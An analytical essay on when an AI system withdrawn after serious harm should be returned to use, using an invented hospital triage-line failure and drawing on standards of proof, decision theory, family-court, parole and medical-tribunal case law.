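# Returning an AI system to use after it has caused serious harm: what must be found, to what standard of proof, and in whose interest

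## The decision to put a system back into use, and the two questions inside it

When an AI system causes serious harm, the company that built it, the organisation that runs it or a public authority may withdraw it. Return to use means putting a withdrawn, suspended or paused system back into operation, in full or under conditions. Older institutions regularly make comparable decisions. Family courts decide whether a child can go home to a parent, and aviation authorities decide whether a grounded aircraft type can fly again.

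In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI system to answer its night telephone line and tell callers whether to come in, wait for a doctor in the morning or stay at home. One night the system tells a woman with early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to rest and call back later. She survives but loses both feet. The hospital group switches the system off the next day. Six weeks later the developer reports that the cause was a software update that made the system lose track of symptoms mentioned early in a long call, and that it has repaired the fault. Meanwhile, callers who used to get an answer in two minutes wait fifty minutes for a nurse. The question is whether the system may be put back into use.

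The decision to put a system back into use involves two questions. The first is how likely the system is to cause the same or similar serious harm again. The answer is the recurrence finding, which rests on evidence such as call logs, test calls and the code of the update. The second is whether, given that likelihood, a return is in the interests of the people it affects. This is the interests judgement, which requires weighing how a return, a conditional return or a refusal would benefit and harm them. Testing cannot settle how many quick answers are worth one missed case of sepsis. Two boards could agree that the repaired system will probably miss one emergency a year and still disagree about whether to switch it on, without either having made a factual mistake.

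If a decision-maker answers both questions at once, strong demand for the system can lower the proof of safety that people ask for. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a proposal for how AI developers should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, want "an extremely high bar" for putting back a model capable of catastrophic failure. They also warn that service contracts that guarantee a minimum running time can create pressure to put a dangerous model back, and they advise developers to write exceptions into those contracts. Users also add pressure. O'Brien (2024), in *Deployment corrections*, a summary of the same work, notes that they may come to depend on a new model, so that restricting it does harm too. That harm belongs in the judgement about interests, but it is not evidence that the repair works.

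A board angered by meeting the injured woman may instead demand a certainty that no test could supply. Research cited in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) suggests that judges and jurors adjust the proof they require to the crime and the punishment. Senior judges have disagreed about how far they should. In a 2008 child-protection ruling, Baroness Hale held that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of its consequences changes the standard, as reported in Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008). Justice Dixon was more flexible in the Australian case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), holding that how readily a tribunal should feel satisfied depends partly on the consequences of the finding. Niall (2025) quotes this view with approval in *Lessons in Mathematics*.

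Part of the disagreement over returning a system to use goes away once we separate past harm from future harm. The severity of a future injury like the woman's can justify a demand for more proof, but her own injury cannot do so by itself, because it is the same whether or not the system returns.

A single word can also hide the fact that the two questions have been merged. Experts often report a risk as "low", "medium" or "high". Jellema relays the objection that these labels conceal a value judgement, because whether a 50% chance of reoffending counts as high depends on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is. A developer who calls a repaired system "acceptably safe" likewise combines a probability with an opinion about how much risk other people should bear, and the reader cannot tell them apart.

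### Standard, burden and default

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a disputed fact as established. Civil courts in England and Australia use the balance of probabilities, which requires that the fact be more likely than not; US lawyers call this preponderance of the evidence. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023) argues that a claimant has a right to the money if the claim is true and the defendant has an equal right to keep it if the claim is false, so neither side should carry more of the risk of error. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. US law also has a standard in between, clear and convincing evidence. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*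 (2012), it applies in some civil cases where more is at stake, such as findings of fraud or the removal of citizenship.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a fact, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is not enough. Leggatt thinks the burden exists for cases where the evidence is too thin to support a finding either way. Lawyers sometimes call it a tie-breaker, but he thinks ties hardly ever happen. His main example is the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean. The owners blamed a collision with a submarine and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine highly improbable, but he accepted the owners' explanation because he thought the insurers' was all but impossible. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, reversed him because he could simply have said that the owners had not proved their case. Anyone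 investigating an AI failure could make the same mistake. If a developer eliminates every explanation except the software update, that alone does not show that the update was to blame.

The default outcome is what happens to the system if nobody proves anything. It may stay off until someone shows that it is safe, or it may come back on a set date unless someone shows that it is dangerous. The same evidence can lead to either result, depending on who must prove what and to what standard. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that the repair worked. If the developer must prove the repair to a standard of 90%, the system stays off. If instead a regulator must prove on the balance of probabilities that the fault remains, the system returns, because the fault is only 20% likely to remain.

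Leggatt's general principle is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever needs the finding in order to succeed. In the hospital case that is the developer, which also holds most of the evidence.

### Past facts and forecasts

Courts treat past events differently from future ones. A past event either occurred or did not, and once a judge finds that it more likely than not occurred, the law treats it as fact. Lord Hoffmann, in *In re B (Children)* (2008), compared this to a binary system with only the values 0 and 1. Niall points out that some mathematical uncertainty usually remains after such a finding, but that in law the finding is certain and final.

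Nobody can prove a future event in this way. A court can only estimate how likely it is, and a chance well below half still counts. According to a passage from *Davies v Taylor*, quoted in McGregor (2009), *McGregor on Damages*, the difference between 51% and 49% matters little for a future event but decides the case for a past one. In *Malec v JC Hutton* (1990), which Niall discusses, the High Court of Australia held that judges assessing damages should take a future chance into account unless it is speculative (under about 1%) or practically certain (over about 99%). A 10% chance that an injured worker will need a $50,000 operation therefore adds $5,000 to the award.

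So a court could find it more likely than not that the update caused the night-line failure, and on that basis find a 10% chance of another serious failure within a year. That 10% can matter without proof that a recurrence is more likely than not. English judges deciding whether to take a child into care reason in the same order, as the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) explains.

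Treating a probable fact as certain can, however, lead a court to a finding that is probably false. Leggatt recounts a case in which Mr Justice Mostyn had to decide whether someone had switched off a sick baby's oxygen. For illustration, the judge put the chance that the tap had been turned off at all at 55%, and the chance that, if so, a student nurse had done it by accident at 60%. A court that decides each question separately, and treats any answer above 50% as certain, would find against the nurse. But multiplying the two figures gives a 33% chance that she turned it off by accident, so she probably did not do it.

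The same thing can happen to a finding about recurrence. Suppose the board is 90% sure that the repair worked. If it did, the chance of another serious failure in the next year is 1%; if it did not, the chance is 30%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% plus 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. A board that first declares the fault repaired and then forecasts on that basis will report 1%, leaving out about three quarters of the risk. Courts have a good reason to treat a probable finding as certain, since they must decide liability and end a dispute. A board deciding whether to return a system to use has less need to do this, and would do better to include its doubt about the cause in the forecast.

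The amount of evidence behind a forecast also matters. A few hundred clean test calls cannot rule out a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand. To account for this kind of uncertainty, some writers on preventive detention want one standard for the probability of harm and another for confidence in that probability. Jellema cites Vars's analysis of data on a real risk-assessment instrument, in which a court needed a predicted risk of at least 65% to be 90% confident that a person's true risk of reoffending was over 50%. Slobogin, another scholar in that debate, suspects a "sleight of hand", because a demand for 90% confidence sounds strict even when the risk it refers to is modest. The same concern applies to AI, where 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% is reassuring only to someone who already considers 5% tolerable.

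### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

How sure is sure enough? In the 1960s two legal scholars, Kaplan and Cullison, independently answered with decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let C_false be the cost of wrongly accepting the claim, and C_miss the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_false. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_miss. Accepting is the cheaper course when the former is smaller than the latter, which rearranges to:

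p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is the balance of probabilities. If wrongly accepting the claim is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 3/4. Kaplan took a false conviction to be ten times as bad as a false acquittal and arrived at 10/11, about 91%.

The board could wrongly accept the developer's claim that "the cause has been fixed" and put a faulty system back on the night line, or wrongly reject it and leave callers queuing for no reason. If the board thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, it should accept the claim only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. If the engineering team is only 80% sure, the board should not return the system to use, even though that level of certainty would be enough to win a civil lawsuit.

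Placing conditions on a system's return can change this calculation. If a nurse reviews every long call before the caller hangs up, a surviving fault does less damage, and the ratio might fall from nine to one to three to one. The bar would then be 75%, and the team, at 80%, would clear it. Being able to let a system partly return gives a board an advantage over a court, which, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, cannot find a defendant partly liable in proportion to the evidence.

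One weakness critics have found in Kaplan's reasoning is that it counts only mistakes, although correct decisions have value too. Jellema cites calculations by Laudan and Saunders showing that, even if a false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal, reasonable assumptions about the value of correct verdicts can put the standard anywhere from 55% to 95%. The solution is to measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision on the same facts. C_false is then how much worse it is to run a faulty system than to keep it off, and C_miss is how much worse it is to keep a sound system off than to run it. With these definitions, the short formula gives the same answer as the longer one Tribe proposed to include all four outcomes.

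The harder step is deciding how bad each kind of error is. For a hypothetical detention law, Jellema first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10%. He finds that unreasonably low, revises his assumptions and ends up near 50%. He defends this as an honest back-and-forth between principles and intuitions, with every assumption open to challenge. That may work for a legislator with no stake in the result, but a developer with a system to sell could use the same method to lower the threshold until its test results meet it. This is a reason for someone else to set the ratio before the results arrive.

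Leggatt would add that we seldom have a rational basis for putting a percentage on a past event, and he is probably right about most incidents. The formula is better for exposing assumptions than for computing answers. A board that accepts "probably fixed" has in effect treated the two mistakes as about equally bad, and someone should ask whether the board intended that.

The formula brings people's interests back into the recurrence finding through the harms it includes. The board can't avoid this, but it should count those interests openly and only once. If it has already lowered the standard of proof because of long queues, citing them again in full as a reason for return would count them twice.

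### Whose costs

These losses fall on four groups. The harmed parties are the people or organisations that the incident injured, here the woman who lost her feet. The people at risk are those the system could harm if it returns, and nobody can yet name them. Those who benefit are mostly callers with simple complaints who want a quick answer. The responsible parties are those answerable for the system, here the developer and the hospital group, which is the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use).

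The callers who benefit from the line and the callers it puts at risk can be the same people, since someone it helps on most nights is in danger on the night she has sepsis. But the fault affected long calls, so patients with complicated histories face most of the danger, while people with a sore throat get most of the convenience. The developer would gain revenue from the system's return and might lose money in a lawsuit, but neither is evidence of what the return would do for callers. The injured woman may want the system permanently withdrawn, or she may care more about an admission of fault.

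A 2011 study by Scurich and John, which Jellema describes, shows how far such groups can differ. They asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists to compare the mistake of restraining a patient who did not need it with that of failing to restrain one who did. The median former patient thought one needless restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain. The median doctor thought one failure as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the formula, the patients' ratio requires staff to be more than 99% sure before using restraints, while the doctors' ratio requires them to be only 12.5% sure. Averaging those two answers would produce a standard that neither group accepts. Whoever sets the standard for a return to use is therefore also choosing whose judgment of how bad each mistake is will count, and the responsible party has the most obvious reason to want to make that choice.

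In each of the eight cases below, a court, a regulator or a company had to decide on a return after serious harm or a serious warning of it, and the grounds or terms of the decision are on record. The cases differ in who had to prove what, in how far the decision-maker separated the finding from the judgement, and in whether those harmed, those at risk and those benefiting were the same people.

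## Family courts: sending a child home after serious harm

In England and Wales, a local authority that wants to keep a child away from home long term must ask the family court for a care order, which gives the authority parental responsibility. By the final hearing the child has often spent months with foster parents under an interim order, so in practice the court decides whether the child goes home. The Children Act 1989 splits that decision into two stages.

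At the first stage, the local authority must show that the case crosses the threshold in section 31(2). The court can make a care order only if it is satisfied that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, and that the cause is either care below the standard one could reasonably expect of a parent or the child being beyond parental control. If the authority fails to show this, the court cannot make the order, even if the judge thinks the child would do better elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court recounted in *Re J* that the 1985 review that led to the Act rejected a general welfare test because it would have given families too little protection against the state.

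Only a case that crosses the threshold reaches the welfare stage, where the child's welfare is the paramount consideration. The judge works through the checklist in section 1(3), which covers the child's wishes, needs, age and background, the likely effect of a change in circumstances, any harm the child has suffered or risks suffering, the parents' capabilities and the other orders available. The court may make an order only if that would be better for the child than making none.

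The order must also be proportionate, because removal interferes with the right to family life. The test is strictest for adoption against the parents' wishes. Baroness Hale wrote in *Re B* (2013) that a court may sever the tie between parent and child only in exceptional circumstances, "where nothing else will do", and the Court of Appeal quoted her in *Re D (Threshold Findings and Final Orders at IRH)* (2025). The majority in *Re B* thought adoption was proportionate for that child. Baroness Hale dissented on the same findings of fact because she thought it was not.

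In a later case about three children at risk of sexual harm at home, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a judge must assess how likely the harm is, what its consequences would be, how far protective measures could reduce the risk, and how the options compare for the child's welfare before making a care order. The court unanimously allowed the appeals. It sent the cases back for rehearing because of how the judge had assessed the options for reducing the risk, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court allows appeals over care orders after judge adopted flawed process*.

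The court therefore considers the likelihood of harm at both stages. At the threshold it decides whether harm is likely enough to justify going further. At the welfare stage it weighs that likelihood against what the child would lose by staying away from home. The findings from the first stage also determine which safeguards make sense at the second. Sir Andrew McFarlane, then the senior family judge, warned in a passage quoted in *Re D* that without detailed findings about what threatens a child, a court is unlikely to be able to judge a plan to protect that child.

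### Proved facts and real possibilities

The leading case on the threshold is *In re H and Others (Minors)* (1996). A girl of 15 told the police that her mother's partner, Mr R, had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him of rape. The local authority still applied for care orders for her three younger sisters, solely on the ground that he had abused her and might abuse them. The judge was unimpressed by Mr R's evidence and thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth. But he was not sure enough to find that the abuse had happened, so he dismissed the applications. The House of Lords upheld his decision by three to two.

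All five Law Lords agreed on what "likely" means. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech for the majority, held that it means a real possibility, one that a court cannot sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. He gave the example of someone who asks, before a walk in the hills, whether it is likely to rain. The walker wants to know about any serious risk of rain, and a 40% chance would be worth mentioning. The worse the feared harm, the less likely it has to be, which also follows from the error-cost formula. In *Re S-B (Children)* (2009), Baroness Hale explained that a smaller chance justifies action to prevent a child's death than to prevent a child from missing school.

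Past facts must be proved on the balance of probabilities. Lord Nicholls added that serious wrongdoing is usually rarer than minor wrongdoing, so a court needs stronger evidence before it can conclude that something serious probably happened. Lawyers and lower courts took this to mean that the standard of proof itself rises with the seriousness of the allegation, a view Baroness Hale rejected in 2008. Lord Hoffmann pointed out, in a passage the UK Supreme Court later cited, that once it is clear somebody assaulted a child, the rarity of such assaults doesn't help the court decide who did it. One of the possible culprits did, however unlikely that would have seemed beforehand. A developer would make the same mistake if it relied on its system's low failure rate to deny that the system caused a particular failure, when some system certainly did.

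A majority of the Law Lords held that a forecast of harm must rest on proved facts, and that an allegation the authority fails to prove must be disregarded. The House unanimously reaffirmed this in *In re B (Children)* in 2008. As a result, the trial court in that case should have told the expert witness that it was not satisfied the allegations were true, and that they could not be the basis for a current risk of the same harm. Family Law reported that Baroness Hale also held that the balance of probabilities applies to the facts behind the welfare decision as well as to those behind the threshold.

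### Two allegations at 45%

Suppose two people independently accuse a father of seriously harming a child, and the judge thinks each allegation is 45% likely to be true. The chance that both are false is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one is true is about 70%. A judge who decides them separately finds neither proved and must then assess the risk of future harm as if the father had harmed nobody. If the chance of serious harm at home is 40% when he has done it before and 2% when he has not, the court must treat the risk as 2% under the rule, although it is about 28% when the uncertainty is taken into account.

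The rule can also exaggerate a risk, for the same reason as in the case of the baby's oxygen. If two allegations are each just over 50% likely, the court treats both as facts, although they are probably not both true.

In real cases, allegations against one person are rarely independent in the way the example assumes, and a court can consider all the evidence before deciding whether any of them is proved. Lord Nicholls also emphasised that many other facts may count, including threats, a child's abnormal behaviour and parents' poor responses to complaints. Small facts can together show that harm is likely. In *Re H*, though, he thought the surrounding facts gave no reason to fear for the eldest girl's sisters unless she had been telling the truth.

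Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, gave the example of an air-raid warning officer in 1940 who receives five unconfirmed reports of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. The officer cannot say that any one of the aircraft was probably a bomber, but would be right to sound the alarm. The reports are evidence of a risk whether or not each is accurate. The judge in the abuse case had similarly found several smaller facts proved: the girl's account was consistent and detailed, Mr R had lied about never being alone with her, and one of her sisters had described inappropriate behaviour. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought that together these facts were enough evidence for a finding of risk. He feared that the majority's rule would leave courts unable to protect even the girl who had made the complaint.

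Lord Lloyd, the other dissenter, objected that evidence too weak to prove an allegation is still evidence. He imagined a case with three or four separate causes for concern, each supported by credible evidence and perhaps by a child psychiatrist, but none proved. Under the majority's approach, the court could do nothing. He thought Parliament had asked a simple question, whether there was a serious risk of future harm, and that judges should answer it on all the evidence.

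The majority relied partly on the wording of the Act. A local authority must investigate when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" harm, and a court can make an interim care order on "reasonable grounds for believing" that the threshold conditions exist. To make a full care order, the court must be "satisfied" that they exist. Lord Nicholls inferred that Parliament wanted more than suspicion for a full order. He also thought it would be odd if the same evidence could fail to show that a child was suffering harm but still show that the child was likely to suffer it.

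He also argued that if a possibility of abuse were enough, the burden of proof would shift to the parents, who would have to disprove any credible allegation. This objection is strong when the whole case depends on one witness, because innocent parents can rarely prove that nothing happened. It is weaker when several independent people report similar things.

Later judges added that wrongful removal is itself a serious harm. In *Re J*, Lord Hope recalled a case in which the authorities had removed eight children from three families in Ayrshire on inadequate evidence. Setting the orders aside took several years, and reuniting the families took months of skilled work after that. Baroness Hale argued that because the courts had set the required likelihood of future harm so low, they had all the more reason to insist on a firm factual basis.

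None of these arguments shows that ignoring doubtful evidence makes a forecast more accurate. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged this in a 2008 speech, reproduced by the blog Stop Injustice Now (2008). He saw "no conceptual reason" why every fact behind a prediction must be proved, and thought that the air-raid approach might be prudent in other settings, but the House had decided that it was wrong for section 31. The rule protects families from wrongful removal and accepts in return that some children will stay in danger. The House thus built a judgement about interests into the rules for finding facts.

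### When nobody knows which carer did it

Sometimes a court is sure that somebody injured a child but cannot say who. In *Re S-B*, one of the parents had bruised a four-week-old baby. The judge could not rule out either parent, though she later put the chance that it was the father at 60%. The parents separated, and the mother had another baby. The judge reasoned that, since the mother might have injured the first child, she might injure the second. The UK Supreme Court ordered a complete rehearing before a different judge, because the trial judge had demanded too much proof before identifying who did it, and because a possibility that the mother had hurt one child could not support a prediction that she would hurt another.

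The 60% figure is awkward because, if there are only two suspects and one acted alone, anything short of an exact tie makes one of them more likely than not to have done it. Lord Wilson later suggested that a judge who thinks one suspect is more likely to be responsible should ask whether that is really a finding. With three suspects, each one's probability can fall below 50%. In *Lancashire County Council v B* (2000), the judge could not say whether a baby's mother, father or childminder had shaken the baby. The same difficulty can arise with AI when a developer, a deployer and a supplier could each have caused a failure.

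*Re J* involved a baby girl who died in 2004, aged three weeks, with multiple rib fractures. The court could not determine which of her parents had injured her, but found that both had colluded to hide the truth. Years later the mother was living with a new partner and three children, one of them her own. The local authority relied only on the fact that she was one of two possible culprits, because it wanted a ruling on whether that was enough to support its case. The UK Supreme Court held that it was not. The mother had gone back to live with the children after the trial judge dismissed the case, and by the time of the appeal the court knew of no further cause for concern.

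The outcome depends on what the court does not know, and on who is now looking after the child:

| What the court cannot decide | At the threshold | At the welfare stage |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone harmed a child | The allegation counts for nothing | The allegation counts for nothing |
| Which carer harmed this child | The case can still cross the threshold | The court weighs the risk from each possible culprit |
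| Which carer harmed another child, when both suspects live with this one | This can be enough | The court weighs the risk from each possible culprit |
| Which carer harmed another child, when only one suspect lives with this one | This is not enough by itself | The court weighs the risk, but only if other facts have met the threshold |

The welfare stage allows for doubt about which parent injured a child. Lord Nicholls held in *Re O* (2003) that, when a court knows one of the two did, it would be "grotesque" to proceed as if neither posed a risk.

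Even in the hardest situation, when only one suspect is now caring for a different child, the court can usually consider other facts. The authority in *Re J* could have relied on findings that the mother had failed to protect her baby, had kept the baby away from health professionals and had colluded in a cover-up. Those findings were true whether or not she had caused the injuries. Baroness Hale listed questions for courts to ask in such cases, including how obvious the injuries were, whether anyone delayed getting medical help, whether drink, drugs or violence played a part, and what has changed since. An investigator who cannot trace an AI system's failure to its source can similarly examine whether the developer ignored warnings or concealed logs.

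The justices disagreed about whether the possibility that a carer was the culprit can add weight to other facts. Lord Wilson, with Lord Sumption's support, thought that a possibility with no weight alone has none when combined with other facts. Most of the court thought it could help to decide the case. As a matter of probability, the majority were right, because a fact too weak to decide a case alone can still make a difference when other facts point the same way.

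Lord Wilson's guidance for the welfare stage is more useful. A judge considering someone who may have caused the earlier harm should study the circumstances of that harm, compare them with those in which the person would now care for the child, and weigh any changes since. The judge should also consider the child's age and characteristics and whether protective measures would be adequate. A board deciding whether to return an AI system to use could apply most of this list to the system.

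### A parent's silence

The threshold protects families only if the court checks that it is met. In *Re D*, the parents of a girl born in December 2024 had largely stopped taking part in the case. The judge had ordered them to respond to the authority's allegations and warned that if they did not, they would be "taken as not disputing" that the threshold was met. In June 2025, at a hearing the parents refused to attend, he made a care order and an order allowing the authority to place the girl for adoption. In a judgment of two and a half pages, he noted the parents' "total lack of engagement" and said he was satisfied that the threshold was met, without saying which facts he had found. But the father had sent in a written response disputing some of the allegations.

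The Court of Appeal set both orders aside. Lord Justice Cobb held that the Act requires the court itself to be satisfied that the threshold is met, so neither agreement between the parties nor a parent's default can settle it. The parents' failure to take part did not prove any of the allegations. He was also troubled that the standard form of court order went further than the judge's version and deemed silent parents to accept the authority's allegations. That could discourage judges from examining the evidence and could in effect make parents disprove the case against them. He suggested telling parents that, if they do not respond, the court may decide the threshold on the authority's written evidence.

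The authority's document was also faulty. The authority relied partly on "reports" of events when it should have stated the events as facts, and it did not explain how some of its complaints, such as the father's dishonesty with professionals, made harm to the child likely. The Court of Appeal expressed no view on whether the girl should eventually go home. She stayed in care under an interim order while the case went back to the family court.

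Silence has a different effect when the silent party carries the burden of proof. If a developer wants its system returned to use but refuses to hand over its logs, it has not proved its case and the system stays off, without anyone having to treat the refusal as an admission. An injured person's failure to reply to a regulator's letter should not count as acceptance that the developer has fixed the fault.

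### Going home after a care order

Under section 39 of the Act, the child, anyone with parental responsibility or the local authority can ask the court to discharge a care order. The threshold plays no part in this decision. In *Re TT* (2021), the Court of Appeal explained that the authority does not have to prove the threshold again and the parents do not have to prove that it is no longer met. The court bases its decision on the child's welfare at the time of the hearing, including any remaining risk, and then checks that the result is proportionate.

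The applicant must produce evidence that discharge would be in the child's interests, whereas in the original case the authority had to justify removal. The old findings still count, but their weight varies. A finding of drug use five years ago may matter little if the parent has been clean for four. A parent who has dealt with every original problem can still lose if the child is settled with foster parents and would suffer from another move.

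The court can also replace the care order with a supervision order without finding the threshold met again. The child then lives at home, and the authority advises and assists the family. Alternatively, the authority can let a child live with a parent while the care order remains in force, so that the authority keeps parental responsibility and can act quickly if things go wrong. If an application for discharge fails, the parent must normally wait six months before applying again. Parents cannot apply for discharge after an adoption, because it ends their legal relationship with the child.

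### The American standard

American law also separates the finding about the parents from the judgement about the child, but it requires stronger proof against the parents when they could lose the child permanently. *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned New York's procedure for permanently ending parental rights. The state had to prove at a fact-finding hearing that the parents had permanently neglected the child. Only if it succeeded did the court hold a second hearing, on the child's best interests. New York required proof of neglect by a preponderance of the evidence, but the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence.

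Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, thought that wrongly ending parents' rights was worse than wrongly preserving them. The first mistake destroys a family unnecessarily, while the second leaves the child in an unsettled situation, often in foster care. He therefore found it unfair to use a standard that divides the risk of error almost equally. He also reasoned that parents and child share an interest in not being separated by mistake until the state proves the parents unfit, so a court should not assume from the start that their interests conflict.

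Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, replied that children also have a strong interest in a stable and loving home, and that years in foster care are a serious harm. In his view, neither side's interests outweighed the other's clearly enough for the Constitution to require that one side bear more of the risk of error.

English courts address the same danger while keeping the ordinary civil standard for past facts, however grave the consequences. The extra protection comes from the rule against relying on unproved allegations and from the strict test for adoption. Santosky instead makes neglect itself harder to prove. A body deciding whether to ban an AI system permanently could reasonably borrow from either approach, because a mistaken ban would be harder to undo than a mistaken suspension.

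### Parole and unproved allegations

The UK Supreme Court took a different view of unproved facts in *R (on the application of Pearce and another) v Parole Board* (2023). Dean Pearce was serving an indefinite sentence for sexual assaults, with a minimum term of three and a half years. The Parole Board may release such a prisoner only if it is satisfied that detention is no longer necessary to protect the public, and in 2019 it refused to release him. It had considered other, unproved allegations of sexual assault and his answers when questioned about them. Pearce argued that an unproved allegation is a "non-fact" that the board had to ignore.

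The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Even in ordinary civil cases, only the facts a party must establish to win need separate proof, and weaker evidence can help prove them. As FTB Chambers explained in *Supreme Court Upholds Parole Board Guidance on Allegations* (2023), no general rule requires the Parole Board to make findings first and then assess risk on those findings alone.

The board must still try to establish what happened if it reasonably can. If it cannot, but thinks there is a serious possibility that an allegation is true, it may give the allegation whatever weight it considers appropriate alongside everything else. The prisoner must have a chance to respond and to argue that the allegation deserves little or no weight, and the board may need to hold an oral hearing. If the information is too limited, the board may disregard the allegation. The court also accepted that several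 allegations from independent sources might justify concluding that a prisoner had engaged in a dangerous course of conduct, even if no single one were proved, which resolves the problem of the two 45% allegations. The Parole Board's *Guidance on Allegations* (2023) now reflects the judgment.

The court left the rule for care orders in place. It noted that the Children Act is worded differently, and held that deciding whether the state may take a child from home is not comparable to deciding whether a prisoner still under sentence can safely be released. According to the case-law site CaseMine, the Court of Appeal later refused to apply the parole approach to Children Act decisions in *K-H (Children)*. It set aside care orders and held that risk assessments must rest on proved facts and proper inferences from them, not on suspicions or "background concerns".

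On this point, an AI system withdrawn after serious harm is more like the prisoner than the child, because it is already off and its developer has no right comparable to a family's right to stay together. If two hospitals independently report that the night telephone line missed an emergency, the board should let the developer respond and still give both reports some weight, even if it can prove neither.

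## Medical tribunals: letting a struck-off doctor practise again

A doctor must be on the medical register to practise in the UK. The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register and investigates complaints. If it thinks a doctor may be unfit to practise, it refers the case to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, whose tribunals can restrict the doctor's work, suspend the doctor or strike the doctor off the register. A tribunal also decides whether a struck-off doctor may return to the register.

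The Medical Act 1983 gives the GMC one overriding aim, to protect the public. *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018) sets out the three parts of this aim. The first, protecting the public's health and safety, is the only one about whether the doctor will harm someone again. The other two are maintaining public confidence in the profession and maintaining proper professional standards.

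Medical tribunals work in stages, as family courts do when they decide whether the threshold is met before considering the child's welfare. But the middle stage of a medical hearing combines a forecast with a value judgement, and a doctor can fail on either.

### Facts, impairment and sanction

A hearing starts with the facts. The doctor may admit some allegations, and the GMC must prove the rest on the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction is conclusive proof of the offence. As in the family courts, a grave allegation does not raise the standard of proof. The tribunal service for paramedics, physiotherapists and several other professions gives its panels the same rule (HCPTS, 2025).

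The tribunal then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired on the day of the hearing. No standard of proof applies, because this is a judgement rather than a finding of fact. Dame Janet Smith, who led the inquiry into the GP and serial murderer Harold Shipman, proposed a test that the High Court judge Cox (2011), in *Council for Healthcare Regulatory Excellence v Nursing and Midwifery Council*, thought suitable for other health professions too. Under this test, a tribunal can find impairment on past conduct alone, because it considers whether the practitioner has put patients at unwarranted risk, brought the profession into disrepute, broken one of its fundamental rules or acted dishonestly, or is liable to do so in future.

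If the tribunal finds the doctor impaired, it then decides the sanction, which may be conditions on the doctor's work, suspension for up to a year, or erasure. It can still issue a warning if it finds no impairment.

New guidance for tribunals covers every hearing that starts on or after 24 November 2025 (Wiltshire, Anderson and Slack, *Sanctions overhaul for doctors*, 2025). It followed complaints that tribunals had been too lenient with sexual misconduct. The Royal College of Surgeons of England (2025) pointed to research in its *Bulletin* in which nearly one in four sanctions were milder than the GMC had proposed. Tribunals now rate the risk a doctor poses to the public as low, medium or high, and the rating leads to a band of expected sanctions for that type of case (British Orthopaedic Association, *Guidance for MPTS Tribunals*, 2025). The guidance sets bands for eight types of case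 (GMC, 2025). Of two barristers at 2 Hare Court (2025), one called the guidance a real improvement, while the other expected more consistent sanctions but worried about how complex the process had become.

The ratings have the problem Jellema described in criminal risk assessment, where calling a risk "low", "medium" or "high" includes an unstated opinion about how much risk is too much. The problem is worse here because protecting the public includes protecting public confidence. A tribunal could call a doctor a medium risk because she might injure a patient or because people would be shocked to see her back at work, and it should state which it means.

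A sanction must also be proportionate. According to *Thampi v General Medical Council* (2026), a note by the law firm Capsticks on a recent appeal, the High Court upheld a finding that a doctor's fitness to practise was impaired but overturned her three-week suspension. Tribunals must consider how a suspension would affect the particular doctor.

### Cohen: can the doctor put it right?

Ronald Cohen, a consultant anaesthetist, looked after a man who had surgery for suspected colon cancer in November 2004. The patient had had a stroke about two months earlier, and Cohen rated his risk as nine out of ten. But Cohen did not discuss the stroke, or the risk of another, with the patient, because he did not want to worry him before a major operation. He also kept poor records. When the patient showed new weakness after the operation, Cohen did not examine him for signs of a stroke or ask a specialist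 to do so. The patient turned out not to have had another stroke.

The disciplinary panel in Cohen's case found misconduct, apparently assumed that impairment followed automatically, and imposed conditions. On appeal, the GMC argued that whether Cohen could correct his failings mattered only to the sanction. Silber (2008), in *Cohen v General Medical Council*, disagreed. He held that it must be highly relevant to impairment that the failing is easy to remedy, that the doctor has remedied it, and that the doctor is highly unlikely to repeat it. He overturned the finding of impairment and gave Cohen a warning.

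Whether a failing can be remedied depends mostly on what kind it is. The GMC's own expert witness thought Cohen's errors were easy to correct and did not criticise how he gave the anaesthetic itself. Silber contrasted this with a doctor whose psychiatric problems make the same conduct likely to continue. Judges are also more sceptical of remediation when the failing is an abuse of trust. In *Yeong v GMC* (2009), which concerned a doctor's sexual relationship with a patient, the court held that efforts to reform may count for much less than after a clinical mistake.

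The best evidence that a doctor has remedied a failing is later work that someone else has checked. In Cohen's case, for example, a colleague monitored his anaesthetic records for 18 months and called his work "first class".

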